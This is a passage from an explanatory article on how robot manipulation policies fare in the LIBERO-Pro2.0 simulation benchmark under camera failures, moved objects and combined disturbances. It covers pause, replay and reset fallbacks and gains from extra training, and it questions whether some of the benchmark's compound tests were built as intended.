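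Frozen images helped when the camera moved or its feed failed, because an earlier picture was better than what the camera then provided. The freeze in effect imputes the last good image, and this raised success after a failed feed for four of the five policies. The fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, lost half its success from the freeze alone.

The obstacle result is more surprising, because old images can't show the policy a new obstacle. Perhaps seeing an unfamiliar object disrupted the policy's movements more than the obstacle itself did. Freezing the images hurt performance when the policy needed to know about a change in the scene but sometimes helped when the new images misled it, so the same fallback could make one compound case much worse and another much better.

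Taking new images more often does not fully solve the problem either. These policies plan several movements at a time, and the researchers varied how many the policies carried out before taking a new image. Across five difficult disturbances, average success was 21.6% when the policies completed every planned movement, 24.1% when they completed half, and 19.2% when they completed an eighth.

### Pause, replay or reset

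*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also compared three responses to a disturbance during a run. *Hold* pauses the arm before the policy continues. *Retry* replays movements recorded in an undisturbed run. *Reset* returns the arm to its position before the disturbance. In the results for π0.5 below, "continue" means that the policy carried on without any of these responses.

| Disturbance | Continue | Hold | Retry | Reset |
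|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera feed fails | 66% | 93% | 99% | 65% |
| Frames freeze, repeat or drop out | 89% | 93% | 99% | 94% |
| Target object moves | 50% | 94% | 0% | 49% |
| Carried object drops | 65% | 92% | 0% | 57% |
| Something displaces the arm | 78% | 89% | 12% | 96% |
| Average of all 20 disturbances | 74% | 93% | 50% | 75% |

Retry is the closest thing to a programmed response in these experiments. It succeeds almost every time when only the images are bad, because it doesn't use them. If the target object has moved, it reaches for the old location and always fails. Averaged across these cases, it lowered success for all five policies, by 17 to 41 points. The researchers didn't test a failed camera feed together with a moved object, but a robot replaying its recording would presumably miss, just as the delivery robot's camera-only fallback failed at the pane of glass. Retry also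 needs a recording of the same task in the same arrangement, which a robot in a real kitchen would rarely have.

Hold raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies. After a pause, π0.5 had the same 93.1% success rate under each of ten disturbances, including a moved camera, and this was almost its undisturbed rate. A camera that stayed in its new position should still have caused trouble after the pause, so the disturbances may have ended before the policy resumed, or never taken full effect. The gains therefore probably overstate how much waiting helps with a lasting change, though it is a sensible response to a temporary problem such as a brief camera failure.

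Pausing lowered OpenVLA-OFT's average success by 16 points. Its success with pausing was about 49% under nearly every disturbance, so the pause itself seems to have caused the drop. Resetting lowered its average by 32 points but made little difference to the other four policies' averages.

### The combinations that collapsed

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested five policies on eight tasks under 20 combinations of two or three disturbances. The table shows some of these combinations. The product is again calculated from π0.5's success rates under each disturbance alone.

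| Combination | Product for π0.5 | Actual for π0.5 | Range across five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight opening, new object colour | 65% | 12.5% | 9.2–12.9% |
| Tight opening, arm and gripper out of step | 59% | 12.1% | 11.3–12.5% |
| Tight opening, arm and gripper out of step, new table texture | 55% | 12.9% | 10.0–12.9% |
| Dropped object, reworded instruction | 62% | 17.5% | 0–17.5% |
| Resized object, new table texture | 76% | 80.8% | 73.8–82.5% |
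| New object colour, new table texture, changed lighting | 80% | 86.7% | 75.0–86.7% |
| Blocked container, displaced arm | 16% | 73.8% | 60.0–80.8% |

The researchers treat the three combinations at the top as their main evidence that robustness to single disturbances doesn't carry over to combinations. Each policy had succeeded in at least 69% of trials under each disturbance alone. These appear to be very severe compound failures.

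Five quite different policies all scored close to 12.5%, or one task in eight. The simplest explanation is that one task remained easy and the other seven became nearly impossible, but this is an inference because the published totals don't separate the tasks. All three combinations include the tight opening, which changes the shapes of the object and container so that one only just fits into the other. No combination with the tight opening produced high scores, but scores stayed near 80% on several that included new colours and textures.

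A new colour doesn't change whether an object fits through an opening. If the tight opening was the same in the single and combined tests, the policies should have been able to make the same movements in both. They could still have failed because they no longer recognised the object, but it would be odd for five policies to fail for that reason at almost the same rate. The opening may have been tighter in the combined version, or something else in the scene may have been wrong. The six rounds of human checks covered 1,648 disturbed tasks, which is close to the 1,680 that 40 tasks with 42 single disturbances each would make, so the checks seem to have covered only single disturbances.

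The results for a blocked container combined with a displaced arm are also suspicious. The policies succeeded in 15% to 21% of trials with only the blocked container, but in 60% to 81% when the arm was also displaced, which is close to their results with the displacement alone. It looks as if the blockage hardly occurred in the combined version. Each disturbance starts when the arm reaches a certain stage of the task, so displacing the arm may have changed when the blocking object appeared, or whether it did.

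However, a task may be possible even if every policy tested fails it. When the researchers changed the timing of the arm's control, most of the 17 policies scored zero, but LingBot-VA still succeeded in 87% of trials. The researchers didn't include it among the five policies they tested on combinations of disturbances. If a person completed the seven doubtful tasks by remote control, that would show they are possible. Until somebody does, the 12.5% results are weak evidence about how disturbances combine.

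The combinations that stayed near 80% are easier to interpret because they mostly change how the scene looks, not the required movements. They show that two or three disturbances together are not necessarily much worse than one.

### Gains from extra training

Policies can learn to handle many of these disturbances. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra examples with changed cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording and images, and with added objects. Its success under disturbances rose from 68% to 80%. Success with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%, although the test angles were only 5 degrees from those in training. The extra examples didn't vary the arm's starting position, and success with a changed starting position rose only from 22% to 30%.

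Newer designs have improved on this without extra training examples that include disturbances. A policy described in *ΔWAM* (2026) learned only from LIBERO's standard demonstrations and succeeded in 87.8% of trials on Fei and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. It succeeded in 96% of trials when the starting position was changed.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested whether such gains carry over to other tasks by training π0.5 on 800 demonstrations with disturbances and 800 ordinary ones, then evaluating it on eight tasks on which it had not been trained with disturbances.

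| Disturbance | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the arm's path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Changed arm position | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Changed camera position | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Moved target object | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Moved container | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

About two-thirds of the average gain comes from the obstacles. Lifting the arm higher could work in any task with something in the way, whereas moving the camera changes how every position in the image corresponds to a position on the table. The policy had also trained on undisturbed versions of the eight test tasks, because the 800 ordinary demonstrations came from all 40 LIBERO tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a policy's practice with a disturbance can transfer to another familiar task, but not that it can transfer to a task that was not in its training data. The researchers also did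 not report how the trained policy handled several disturbances at once.

All these experiments took place in simulation, with one type of robot arm and a small set of household tasks. A real arm can break things, and the disturbances it meets may differ in size from those researchers choose. The policies also learned their responses, so their rates of emergent failure may not apply to systems with written rules. A written controller could stop when a camera feed fails, but these policies keep producing movements whatever images they receive, unless designers add a separate check.
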